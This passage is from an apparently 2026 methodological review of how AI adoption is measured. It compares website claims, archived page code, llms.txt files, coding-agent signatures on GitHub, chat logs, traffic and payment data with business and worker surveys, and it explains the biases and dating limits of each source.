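Firms have a reason to exaggerate their use of AI, since it makes them look modern. Garbers and Gregory argue that their data show no systematic overstatement, because their industry averages correlate strongly with official survey figures (0.94) and the deviations lie on both sides of the fitted line. But a fitted line normally has points on both sides, however much firms exaggerate, and the correlation would still be 0.94 if false claims doubled the measured share in every industry. The correlation is good evidence that website data give the right ranking of industries, but not that they give the right level of adoption.

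Firms may also use AI without disclosing it. Garbers and Gregory found that very few accounting and legal firms reported using AI, although much of their work is the kind AI can do. Those firms may not have adopted it, or they may have seen no benefit in telling clients that they used it. The newspapers discussed in the previous section disclosed AI use in only seven of 200 flagged articles, which suggests that nondisclosure can be very common.

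Some firms exaggerate their AI use on their websites, which raises the total, while others use AI without mentioning it, which lowers the total. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Survey figures are higher. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 25.97% of German enterprises with at least ten staff used AI in 2025. That figure is from a year later than the website data and excludes the smallest firms, so unmentioned AI use may explain only part of the gap.

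Many firms have no website to study. Orbis lists a web address for only 27.5% of its 15.7 million firms in the four countries. Garbers and Gregory call their linked sample broadly representative because its mix of sizes, industries and locations is close to that of Orbis as a whole. Small firms, for example, make up 80.1% of the sample and 85.6% of Orbis. But two small plumbing firms can match on all three and still differ in AI use if only one has a website. The problem is worse where fewer people are online. *Real-time Monitoring of Economic Shocks using Company Websites* (2025) excluded countries with internet use below the EU average from its international comparison, on the grounds that firms there have less reason to keep their sites informative.

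### Dating a tool from page code

Many online tools leave a recognisable line of code on every page that loads them. *PixelConfig* used such lines to study the Meta Pixel, a tracking tool for advertisers, on 18,327 health websites and 10,000 popular ones from 2017 to 2024. The same method would work for studying an AI chatbot on websites.

1. Find a signature, meaning a piece of code that only this tool uses. The PixelConfig team put the pixel on a test site, changed one setting at a time and noted what changed in the code. For a chatbot, the signature might be the address of the vendor's script.
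2. Query the archive's index for all captures of the site. The team asked the Wayback Machine's index for every capture since 2017.
3. Fetch a selection of captures. The team took the home page twice a year, using the captures closest to 1 January and 1 July, and opened each in an automated browser so that its scripts could run.
4. Search the code for the signature. The team looked for the command that starts the pixel and for the customer's ID number.
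5. Bracket the date. The installation should fall between the last capture without the signature and the first one with it.

Suppose a shop's home page has no chatbot script in the July 2023 capture but has one in January 2024. A researcher can narrow this six-month window by checking the captures in between. If the script is missing in September and present in November, the window shrinks to two months, and its midpoint is at most one month from the true date.

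This assumes that each capture is complete. PixelConfig compared live sites with their latest Wayback copies and found the pixel on 101 of the 1,000 popular sites and 72 of the 1,000 health sites, but in only 50 and 43 of their copies. Eight of the 80 missing cases were error pages, and four more contained only the archive's own toolbar. Some of the other sites may have added the pixel since their last capture.

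Finding the signature is therefore much stronger evidence than not finding it. If each capture misses an installed tool with probability $m$, independently of the others, the number of captures that miss it before the first success averages

$$\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

When $m$ is about 0.5, as it is for the popular sites, the delay is one capture, or six months in a half-yearly series. The true date could then lie well before the bracket. If the archive instead fails on the same sites every time, those sites never appear as adopters, which lowers the estimated level of adoption but doesn't delay the dates for the other sites.

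Incomplete captures also make binary search an unreliable way to find when a script was added. With 60 captures of a site, a researcher could check the middle one, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, and find the change after about six downloads. But if one of the checked captures failed to save the script, the search would continue in the wrong half. It is safer to check every capture from the year or so before the script's apparent first appearance.

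Some details are in separate files, which archives save less reliably. For example, the pixel's settings are in a script with its own address. The Wayback Machine had a copy from within a year for 68.3% of pixels on live popular sites and 18.1% of those on health sites. Even so, the trends held among only the sites with data for at least four of the eight years.

The settings also show that a feature's presence can reveal little about the site owner. Two tracking features reached up to 98.4% of the sites because Meta had switched them on by default. AI features can spread the same way. If a chat service adds a language model to its existing widget, thousands of shops may start offering an AI chatbot on the same day without changing their own pages.

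### AI features in the Web Almanac

HTTP Archive regularly crawls millions of websites and records the code they load. *Generative AI*, a chapter in the 2025 edition of its annual report, the Web Almanac, searched the July 2025 crawl for commands that call AI models built into the browser, then looked at some of the sites by hand.

| Browser feature | Desktop sites with the command | What the manual checks found |
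|---|---|---|
| Prompt API, for giving a model any instruction | 0.095% | Mostly Google's advertising script, in a section that did not seem to be active |
| Writer API, for drafting text | 0.127% | Many sites used Protobuf.js, an unrelated program with the same command |
| Translator API | 0.277% | Many sites used Judge.me, a tool for customer reviews |

Very few of these sites seem to have deliberately adopted generative AI. The researchers left the Writer figure out of their charts because it was so unreliable, and the Translator API does not use a large language model. Without manual checks, a signature search would have counted all of these sites as adopters.

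Design is also a poor sign that a site was built with AI. Web developers often joke that AI-built sites are purple, supposedly because models learned from the examples of Tailwind, a popular design toolkit that once used a lot of purple. The three best-known "AI colours" became more common across the web because Tailwind use grew, but they did not become more common among sites that use Tailwind. AI tools may have contributed to Tailwind's growth, since they tend to build with it, but the colours add no evidence of AI use beyond that growth.

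Chat-based site builders are easier to identify because they offer free addresses under their own domain. The number of Lovable addresses in the data grew from 10 at the start of 2025 to 315 in October. Lovable reports 100,000 new projects a day, so the archive holds a tiny fraction of them. The count can help date the growth of such sites but not estimate their number. It also misses sites on their owners' own domains. For Vercel, another hosting company, even the timing is unclear, because it offered such addresses long before it released an AI builder.

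### llms.txt files

In September 2024, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed that websites publish a file called llms.txt, a short guide to the site for language models. HTTP Archive found valid files on 2.1% of pages in July 2025. A year later, Common Crawl requested the file from a random sample of hosts it could reach, and 11.72% returned a text file (*A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive*, 2026). The two samples differ too much to calculate a growth rate from these figures.

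About 22% of the requests succeeded, but nearly half of those returned something other than the intended file, often an ordinary web page or the site's robots.txt. Relying on the status code in the index would have almost doubled the measured adoption rate. Checking the files' contents took one query for their positions in the archive, which cost about $0.30, and reading roughly 8 gigabytes of files.

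Software generated most of the llms.txt files from templates. The website builder Wix accounted for 41% of the files and search optimisation plugins for another 22%, according to Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt*. About a third followed no known template, which would be roughly 4% of the sampled hosts. A business whose site is on Wix may have an llms.txt file without knowing what it is, so the file's date probably reflects a decision by Wix rather than by the business.

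Even a handwritten file shows only that the owner wants AI systems to read the site. Chatbot traces in the text are better evidence of AI use. Common Crawl found them in 1.4% of the files, usually as an unfilled placeholder for the company's name. Another 287 files contained citation markers that ChatGPT leaves when someone copies its answer.

Some plugins include a version number in their files. Such a file can't be older than that version, so the plugin's release history gives the file's earliest possible date even if the archive has only one capture.

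Changes in the crawler can also look like adoption. Before the July 2026 experiment, Common Crawl knew of 27,394 hosts with an llms.txt file from its two previous rounds. The experiment found more than 570,000 files, about 20 times as many, because the crawler had started requesting them. In March 2025, Common Crawl raised the amount it keeps of each page from 1 to 5 mebibytes. A chatbot script near the end of a very long page could therefore first appear in the archive that month, even if the site had used it for years.

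### What each date refers to

| Evidence | Usual precision | What happened on that date |
|---|---|---|
| AI statement in a single scrape | No start date, only "by then" | The firm was already describing AI use or an AI product |
| AI statement in yearly archive data | About a year, often late | The firm first told the public |
| Chatbot script in successive captures | Weeks to months, sometimes late | The tool appeared on a public page |
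| AI feature inside a vendor's script | The vendor's release date, if known | The vendor added the feature |
| Template llms.txt file | The vendor's release date, if known | The site builder or plugin began producing the file |
| Address under an AI site builder | First capture, often late | Someone had published a site there |

Page code gives the narrowest date ranges for adoption, but only for AI tools built into the website. A bank could have thousands of employees using chatbots every day and no AI code on its website. Statements on the website can cover that internal use, though a bank that began in 2023 may not write about it until 2025. Neither page code nor statements show how much anyone uses the tools.

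When a firm advertises an AI assistant for visitors to its website, researchers could test the claim by searching the site's archived pages for the assistant's script. Captures often lose scripts, so a missing script would prove little about a single firm. But researchers could check a sample of live sites to measure how often captures lose them, and then estimate how many of the advertised assistants exist.

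## Platform data: public code, usage logs, traffic and payments

Code-sharing sites, chatbot providers and payment companies keep dated records of what their users do. Some of these records show how much people use AI, which an organisation's website rarely does. AI wrote an estimated 29% of US developers' public Python functions at the end of 2024, and 43.8% of the businesses on one payment platform were paying the AI company Anthropic in August 2026. Anyone can check the public code, but outsiders mostly have to trust the companies that hold the chat and payment records.

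### AI-written functions on GitHub

GitHub is the largest site where developers share code. In a *Science* paper, Daniotti et al. (2026) used it to estimate how much code AI writes. They gathered the commits that 100,097 US developers made to public Python projects from 2019 to 2024. They also sampled 2,000 developers per year from each of five other countries. They extracted 5 million functions (self-contained blocks of code that each do one job) from 31 million commits.

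To train a classifier, the team needed human and AI versions of similar functions. Most of the human functions came from 2018, before capable models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from that description, so both versions did the same job. Pangram pairs its training texts by subject for the same reason. An early version of the paper, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), reports that the training data had about 4,000 human functions and AI versions from three OpenAI models.

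The classifier scored an unseen AI-written function higher than an unseen human-written one 96% of the time. It did somewhat worse on newer models and on code from real chatbot conversations. The team corrected the flagged share with the Rogan-Gladen formula. In the early version, the corrected US share was about zero in 2020, as it should have been.

The US share rose sharply after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Copilot, which completes code as a developer types, came out as a preview in June 2021, so AI was spreading in code more than a year before ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, the share was 29% in the United States, 23% to 24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India. In the early version, the shares were 15% for Russia and 12% for China. China's figure is the least certain, because many Chinese developers use a rival site, Gitee.

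AI wrote 37% of the code of developers who had just joined GitHub and 27% of the code of the most experienced ones. The team inferred gender from first names and found no difference between men and women.

To estimate the effect on output, they compared each US developer's commits in quarters with more and less AI use. Going from no AI use to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. Experienced developers accounted for the whole gain, with 6.2% more commits, while early-career developers used AI more but showed no significant change. This doesn't prove that AI caused the gain, since a developer who starts a new project may both commit more and use AI more. On the other hand, the team estimated each developer's AI use from a handful of functions at a time, and that kind of noise makes real effects look smaller. The early version put the gain at 2.4% for almost the same level of AI use, so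 the result depends considerably on the details of the analysis.

### Signatures of coding agents

These data end just before coding agents became common. A coding agent carries out a whole task, such as fixing a bug, by editing files, running tests and revising the code over many steps. Agents often leave traces in a project, unlike code completion, which leaves no mark on the finished code. Anthropic's Claude Code normally names Claude as a co-author in the commit message. OpenAI's Codex puts its work in branches (separate lines of development within a project) whose names start with "codex/". Many projects also contain a file of instructions for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

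*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of 63 agents. It included only projects with at least 10 stars (bookmarks from other users), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. In February 2026, 22.2% of the projects had at least one trace.

Such traces are rarely wrong. Pairs of authors checked about 400 flagged files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests (proposed changes that maintainers can accept or reject). They found no clear errors among the files, eight among the commits and one among the pull requests. They had already excluded traces that were too ambiguous, such as a file called CONVENTIONS.md, which some projects write for an agent and others for people.

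The team also estimated how many users they had missed. In a later run in April 2026, 18,768 of the older projects had agent files, and 65% of those also had agent commits. Another 15,015 projects had agent commits but no files. If projects that use agents but have no agent files also show agent commits 65% of the time, there must be 15,015 / 0.65 ≈ 23,000 of them. That raises the April estimate from 26% to 33% of projects. Even this may be too low, because developers who keep agent files out of a project may also tend to remove signatures from their commits.

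The lower estimate for these projects was about 15% in October 2025, 22% in February 2026 and 26% in April. As in Garbers and Gregory's website data, a project that adopts an agent almost always stays in the count, even if it tried the agent once and gave up.

Adoption is far higher in new projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), by the same team, examined 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and found agent traces in 72%, or 76% with the allowance for missed users. Among projects with agent traces, agents had signed more than a fifth of the commits in 41% of the new projects and 21% of the older ones.

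This gap resembles the one between new and existing web pages, but part of it probably comes from the sample. A new project had at most seven months to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines, which is much easier with an agent, so the sample misses projects written slowly by hand. Many of the new projects are also tools for AI agents, and people who build such tools are among the most likely to use an agent.

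### Counting signed commits

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, counted 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. Overall activity on GitHub grew much less, with pushes (uploads of one or more commits) rising 80% in the year to early 2026. If total commits grew at a similar rate, the share credited to AI tools rose about elevenfold.

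Claude Code accounts for 87% of the signed commits, but this is a poor estimate of its market share. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2025, a GitHub search for Codex's email address in commits returned 305 results, while a search for its branch names returned 2.1 million. Counting only commits therefore misses nearly all use of Codex. Counting only pull requests undercounts Claude Code, which did not create them as part of its normal workflow until late September 2025. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) uses a dataset of nearly a million agent pull requests from 2025, so its data would understate Claude Code's use.

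One project can also produce thousands of commits that credit an AI. Malo and colleagues describe the Craft suite, an attempt to rebuild Photoshop, Word and ten other commercial programs as free software. It received 11,760 commits in 12 days, and at least 61% of them named an AI co-author.

Instruction files have multiplied too. GitHub searches found about 37,500 AGENTS.md files in October 2025 and 1.1 million a year later, a thirtyfold increase. CLAUDE.md files rose eightfold, from 110,000 to 872,000. Much of the difference may come from projects switching file names, since dozens of agents now read AGENTS.md and some used to have their own files. The search counts are also approximate.

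*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) gives a firmer figure for well-known projects. It checked all 22,854 active projects with at least 1,000 stars in thirteen programming languages and analysed the instructions from 5,998 of them, so at least 26% had one of the two files in October 2026.

| What the study counted | Projects covered | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions written by AI | US developers' public Python code | End of 2024 | 29% |
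| Projects with any agent trace | Created before September 2025 | April 2026 | 26–33% |
| Projects with any agent trace | Created since then | April 2026 | 72–76% |
| Projects with an instruction file | At least 1,000 stars | October 2026 | At least 26% |
| Commits signed by one of five agents | 1,226 long-established projects | June 2025 to August 2026 | 6% |

The 6% figure comes from data in *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026). It leaves out Codex, code completion and every unsigned commit, and all of the projects date from before April 2020, so it doesn't mean that AI use fell after 2024.

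### Missing signatures

Developers can turn off most signatures. Claude Code lets them replace its co-author line with any text, and Cursor, another coding agent, lets users or their company's administrators remove its co-author line. More than 40% of the projects in which Robbes and colleagues found some sign of agents had no such sign in their commits. Some of these projects' developers may have set up an agent and never used it, but others had given the agent written instructions never to sign.

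Some developers have a reason to hide their use of AI. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and had no AI signature. The maintainer closed it with a comment that it was probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the comment. The contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion. A count based on signatures would classify this pull request as human-written.

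Changes in default settings are a bigger problem for dating AI adoption than a constant rate of hiding AI use. Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, changed its default for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases. If such a change raised the share of AI-assisted commits with a signature from 20% to 40%, the number of signed commits would double without any change in how people worked.

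To test whether software can recognise agent commits without signatures, Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from 7.8 million commits and trained detectors on the rest of the content. The best detector ranked an agent commit above a human one 86% of the time. Most of the signal came from the size of the change and the length of the message. The median message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people.

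That is too weak when 6% of commits come from agents. At the cutoff the team chose, only a third of the commits that the best detector flagged were signed by an agent. Some of the rest may be unsigned agent commits, which the team had to count as human. But the detectors also did badly on agents missing from their training data, and one detector did little better than chance on Claude Code.

Signatures can therefore show that a project had used an agent by a certain date, and often by a certain minute, but not when its developers first used AI. A developer who used Copilot's code completion from 2021 and moved to Claude Code in 2025 would appear in these data as a 2025 adopter.

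### Public and private code

Most commercial code is in private repositories, which none of these studies could include. Daniotti et al. argue that their results carry over to some extent, because commercial software depends heavily on open-source code and because their 29% is close to what Microsoft and Amazon have claimed for their own programming. The company figures are fairly weak support, because both companies sell AI tools and a company's "share of code written by AI" may count accepted suggestions, lines or whole changes.

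AI use in private repositories could be higher or lower than in public ones. An employer can buy agents for every developer and require their use, or ban them to keep its code confidential. Volunteers make their own choice and often pay for agents themselves. The programming language also matters, since Python makes up only about 17% of code on GitHub. A large company could partly answer the question by running Robbes and colleagues' search on its own private repositories and publishing the totals.

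### Chat logs

OpenAI and Anthropic publish studies of how people use their chatbots, and both use a language model to sort the conversations so that nobody has to read them. For OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, released in September 2025, software first removed personal details from a sample of messages. A model then labelled each message by fixed criteria, such as its topic and whether it was for work. The researchers saw only the labels. To test the criteria, they compared the model's labels with human judgements on a public collection of chats.

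Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with its chatbot, Claude, to a US government list of job tasks. A model summarises the conversations, and software groups similar ones. Analysts see only descriptions of groups large enough to hide any one user.

The sorting model makes mistakes, as a text detector does, so the published shares can shift when a company switches to a better model, even if people's behavior stays the same.

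ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and the share of messages unrelated to work had risen from 53% to 73% in a year. The Next Web reported that ChatGPT had 900 million by February 2026.

The users of one chatbot can differ greatly from those of another. Programming made up about 4% of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's study, while computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of Claude conversations in Anthropic's. The two categories aren't identical, but neither company's logs could represent AI use as a whole.

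New features also change how people use a chatbot. In Anthropic's data from August 2025, people handed the whole task to Claude in 49% of conversations and worked through it with Claude in 47%. By November the figures were 45% and 52%, reversing what might have looked in August like the start of a steady move towards automation.

### Country estimates and web traffic

Microsoft's AI diffusion reports estimate how many people in each country use generative AI from any provider. Microsoft starts with anonymised data from its own products, then adjusts for differences between countries in devices, operating systems and internet access. It estimated that 16.3% of the world's population used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half. Among people of working age, the figure was 64.0% in the United Arab Emirates and 28.3% in the United States.

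These adjustments matter most where few people use Microsoft's products. In a country where most people go online only by phone, the estimate depends heavily on Microsoft's assumption about how phone users compare with PC users. Comparing the same country in two periods is safer than ranking countries, provided the method stays the same.

Web-traffic firms such as Similarweb estimate visits to AI sites from panels of people who share their browsing data and from figures provided by some site owners. In January 2026 Similarweb put ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI sites at about 65%, down from about 87% a year earlier. ChatGPT's visits would still have grown over that year if total visits to these sites rose by more than about a third (87/65 ≈ 1.34).

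Counts of website visits leave out use through phone apps, coding agents and AI features inside other products. If a million people move from a chatbot's website to its app, traffic falls even though use stays the same. But unlike company announcements, traffic data cover rival providers with one method and come from a firm that doesn't sell the chatbots.

### Card payments

Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, publishes an index of the share of its customers that pay for AI. According to The Decoder, the index covers payments by corporate card or invoice and counts how many companies pay each provider, not how much they spend or use.

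| Month in 2026 | Any AI provider | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 46.8% | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April | Just over 50% | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| August | Not given here | 43.8% | Not given here |

The January figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). For April, Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports the two companies' shares, and VentureBeat reports the total. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* covers August, when Anthropic gained only 0.34 percentage points and growth in overall adoption slowed.

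Different providers' customer shares can't be added together to measure total adoption, because some businesses pay more than one provider. In April, Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares added up to 66.7%, but only a little over 50% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least about 16% must have paid both. Between January and April, Anthropic's share rose 15 points while the total rose only 3 or 4, so most of its new customers were probably businesses that already paid another provider and either added Anthropic or switched to it. Anthropic's share alone would therefore overstate the growth in business adoption.

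Ramp's results are shares of its own customers, though it describes them as shares of "U.S. businesses". Firms that choose a fairly new finance platform may also be quick to try AI, which would raise the figures. The figures are lowered because the index misses free accounts, subscriptions that employees pay for themselves, and probably most AI that comes as part of a larger software package. Google's share was only 4.5% in January, although its office software includes AI features. A firm that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud service may show up only as a customer of Amazon.

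### Accounts, automated use and selective figures

Providers can count accounts more easily than they can count people. Someone with separate ChatGPT accounts for home and work can count as two users, while a family that shares a login counts as one. If 900 accounts belong to 750 people, the account total overstates the number of users by 20%. If more people open second accounts, the overcount grows and looks like adoption.

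Automated use distorts counts of messages or billed tokens, just as one operator's script can inflate a count of documents. Providers can separate chats from automated access fairly well, and Anthropic reports on the two separately, but outsiders who see only a total can't separate them.

Companies also choose which figures to publish, and they have little reason to announce a missed target. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, but The Next Web reported that OpenAI's internal goal had been one billion by the end of 2025. If a company releases user numbers only after good months, a curve drawn through them will be too smooth and will turn down too late. Figures published on a fixed schedule, such as Ramp's monthly ones, are less prone to this problem.

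### OpenAI's $20 billion correction

Revenue figures, like user counts, depend on definitions. In August 2026, Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report on OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In September, many outlets reported $70 billion. In October, Axios reported that the real figure was about $20 billion lower. Its sources said the $70 billion had been adjusted upwards to count sales through partners in full.

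Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model, and the cloud company passes $60 on to the model's developer. The developer can report either $100 or $60 in revenue for the same amount of AI use. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) points out that Anthropic counts some of these sales in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

Plotting the August and September reports on one chart would have shown growth of 75% in about a month. With the corrected figure of about $50 billion, growth was 25%. The same mismatch affects comparisons between companies. When Axios compared Anthropic and OpenAI in September, Anthropic expected to pass $65 billion in annualised revenue during the year and OpenAI expected to pass $40 billion, but part of that gap came from differences in accounting.

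Even with consistent accounting, revenue tracks adoption only loosely. It rises when a provider raises prices or existing customers move to expensive agents, and it excludes people who use free accounts. A price cut can lower revenue while use grows.

### Questions on Stack Overflow

AI use can also show up indirectly, as a decline in other activities. Programmers post questions on Stack Overflow for others to answer, but a chatbot can now answer many of them immediately. Malo and colleagues counted 986 new questions on the site in September 2026, down 99.1% from the 2022 level. The monthly total peaked at about 207,000 in March 2014.

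The decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it. Many common questions already had answers on the site, and its moderators closed repeats of them. Programmers could also ask for help in chat groups or on a project's GitHub page. Once fewer experts visit to answer questions, people have less reason to ask, so even a small initial loss can grow without any further increase in AI use.

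To isolate the effect of ChatGPT, a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese programming forums, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where the early chatbot was less useful. Activity on Stack Overflow fell about 25% relative to these forums within six months of ChatGPT's release. This drop is decent evidence that many programmers had started using chatbots by the spring of 2023, but we can't infer how many from it, because a few frequent askers may account for much of it.

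The comparison gets harder with time because programmers everywhere now have capable models and chatbots have become good at mathematics. The question count also has little room left to fall. Stack Overflow gets fewer than 1,000 questions a month, and even if that fell to zero, we could not tell whether AI use among programmers had grown by 5% or by 500%.

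## How traces compare with surveys

Survey estimates of AI adoption vary almost as much as estimates from traces. In late 2025, three surveys of US workplaces estimated that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used it, and 78% of workers had an employer that used it. Surveys and traces of the same population often show the same industries using AI most, but they rarely give similar figures for how many people or firms use it.

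### The US Census Bureau's firm survey

The main source on AI use by American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The survey has a sample of 1.2 million businesses. The Bureau sends it to 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each firm gets it about once every twelve weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 20,000 firms answered each round in late 2025. Because nine in ten don't answer, the results could be biased if AI users are more or less willing to respond than other firms.

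From September 2023 the Bureau asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. In November 2025 it changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Almost all of the rise came from the new wording. Adoption under the old question had been growing by about 4 percentage points a year, or less than one point over two months.

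The change also narrowed the relative gaps between industries. Allen reports increases of 10.6 points in professional services, which works out to a rise from 23% to 33%, and 7.5 points in manufacturing, from 5% to 12%. Professional firms had been almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report AI use, and were less than three times as likely after the change. A consultant who drafted reports with a chatbot could already have called that producing a service, but a factory couldn't have said the same of using one for its advertising.

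Adoption under the broader question rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a page by the consultancy Kent Applied. The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order renamed the technology, and began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It also replaced technical examples such as machine learning with everyday ones such as marketing and coding (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026).

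The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%. At the previous three months' pace of growth, they would have been about 25.1% and 25.6%. This shortfall of less than a percentage point is too small to attribute to the new name, since the series had fallen by 1.4 percentage points between two rounds earlier in the year with no change in wording. The unfamiliar name may also have lowered the count while the clearer examples raised it.

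The Bureau selects a new sample of firms every year, which can also disturb the trend. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart in which AI use by firms with at least 250 employees seemed to fall from about 14% to 12%. The decline began in the summer, and the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* gives 14 July 2025 as the start of a new sample, so the change of firms may account for part of the decline. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms that size reported using AI, up from about 30% in February, when the survey question had the same broad wording.

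### Surveys of workers and the public

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask workers directly about their use of AI. Their quarterly Real-Time Population Survey covers about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64, who come from a commercial online panel and receive a small payment. Because the panel isn't a random sample of the population, the team sets targets for age, education, income and other characteristics, and weights the answers to match official data. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that the results also agree with government surveys on characteristics the team did not target, such as earnings.

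The share of employed respondents who answered yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 2026). It dipped to 31.0% in late 2024, but with roughly 3,500 workers per round, chance alone can produce a change of about 2 points. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026) reports that 62% of adults under 65 used generative AI at work or privately in May 2026, up from 45% in August 2024.

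Pew's figures are lower. About half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, and 24% did so daily. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) puts the share at a third in 2024, when Pew asked whether people had "ever used" one. Someone who had tried ChatGPT once could answer yes to the 2024 question and no to the new one, so the change in wording probably hides some of the growth.

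Pew's half is lower than the other survey's 62% partly because Pew includes people over 64, who make up a little over a fifth of US adults. If a quarter of them use chatbots, Pew's result implies that about 56% of younger adults do. The remaining gap is small, given that Pew surveyed people three months earlier and left out generative AI tools other than chatbots.

Survey estimates of AI use at work vary more widely. A Gallup survey of 23,717 employees in February 2026 found that half used AI in their job at least occasionally over a year, while 28% used it daily or weekly (Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026)). Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* (2026) cites an October 2025 Pew report in which only about one in five workers used AI on the job. Yet in Pew's February 2026 survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots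 for work tasks. Use at work can hardly have doubled in a few months, so the two Pew questions must have captured different amounts of use.

News reports sometimes present household survey figures as figures for individuals. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) opens by saying that 57% of Americans have used AI tools. The Census Bureau's question, from June 2025, was whether anyone in the respondent's household had used AI in the past two months. If two adults in a household each had an independent 35% chance of being a user, the chance that at least one was a user would be $1 - 0.65^2 = 58\%$.

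### Europe's firm survey

Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, coordinates a yearly survey that asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies, such as speech recognition and language generation, for any purpose. In 2025, 20% did, up from 13.5% a year earlier and 7.7% in 2021, and national shares ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark (The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*). Only 8.8% of firms used AI to generate written or spoken language, so the 20% figure doesn't reliably show how many use generative AI.

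European firms were five times as likely to use AI for any purpose as for production. If the same ratio held in the US, where 7% of firms reported using AI for production in early 2025, about 34% would have used it for any purpose. When the Census Bureau asked its broader question, it found half that share. The St. Louis Fed economists suggest that one general question misses uses that firms recall when shown a list of eight technologies. Two longer Census questionnaires with more detailed lists did find higher rates.

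American firms may also have read the old question more broadly than it was written. That would fit the results by industry, because the new wording made the smallest proportional difference in professional services, where almost any office task could count as producing a service.

### Firms, workers and executives

The 78% at the start of this section comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives that weights each firm by its number of employees. Allen compares this figure with the Census Bureau's 18% of firms and attributes much of the difference to the surveys' different units and samples, since large firms employ most people and use the most AI.

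*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) weighted the Census answers by employment, which raised the share from 18% to 32%. Weighting therefore explains only 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys. The other 46 must come from differences in the questions, who answers them and which firms take part.

Executives may know more about their firm's AI use than whoever fills in the Census form, or they may count minor use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, though the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The mix of firms also affects the results. McKinsey's 2026 survey found that nearly nine in ten organisations used AI, but 36% of its respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption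 in 2026*).

The 32% also conflicts with the worker survey, and the mismatch suggests that many firms don't know their staff use AI. If 41% of workers use AI for their jobs, at least 41% should work at firms where someone uses it, but the firms that reported any use employ only 32% of workers. If both figures are right, at least a fifth of the workers who use AI had an employer that did not report it. The time window cannot explain this, because 35% of workers had used AI in the past week alone.

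The true fraction would be larger, since not everyone at an AI-using firm uses AI. If half the staff at those firms do, they account for 16 of the 41 points, and the other 25 points are workers at firms that answered "no" or "do not know". The comparison is rough because the worker survey includes government employees, whom the business survey leaves out. Some firms may also have considered a few employees' chatbot use too trivial to report. Allen doubts that use hidden from management is still a major cause of the differences, because so many executives report AI use. But those executives answered a different survey, so their answers are weak evidence of what the Census respondents knew.

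### From a survey share to a flag rate

A survey and a text trace of the same people would differ even if every answer were honest and every detector error known. Suppose 40% of writers use AI, each of them uses it for a quarter of their documents, and a detector catches 70% of those documents. The share of all documents that the detector flags is then

$$0.40 \times 0.25 \times 0.70 = 7\%.$$

"Two in five writers use AI" and "the detector flagged 7% of documents" can both be correct, because the first counts writers and the second counts documents. If a share $a$ of writers use AI for a share $k$ of their documents, and users and non-users write equally many documents, the prevalence in the Rogan-Gladen formula is $p = a\,k$.

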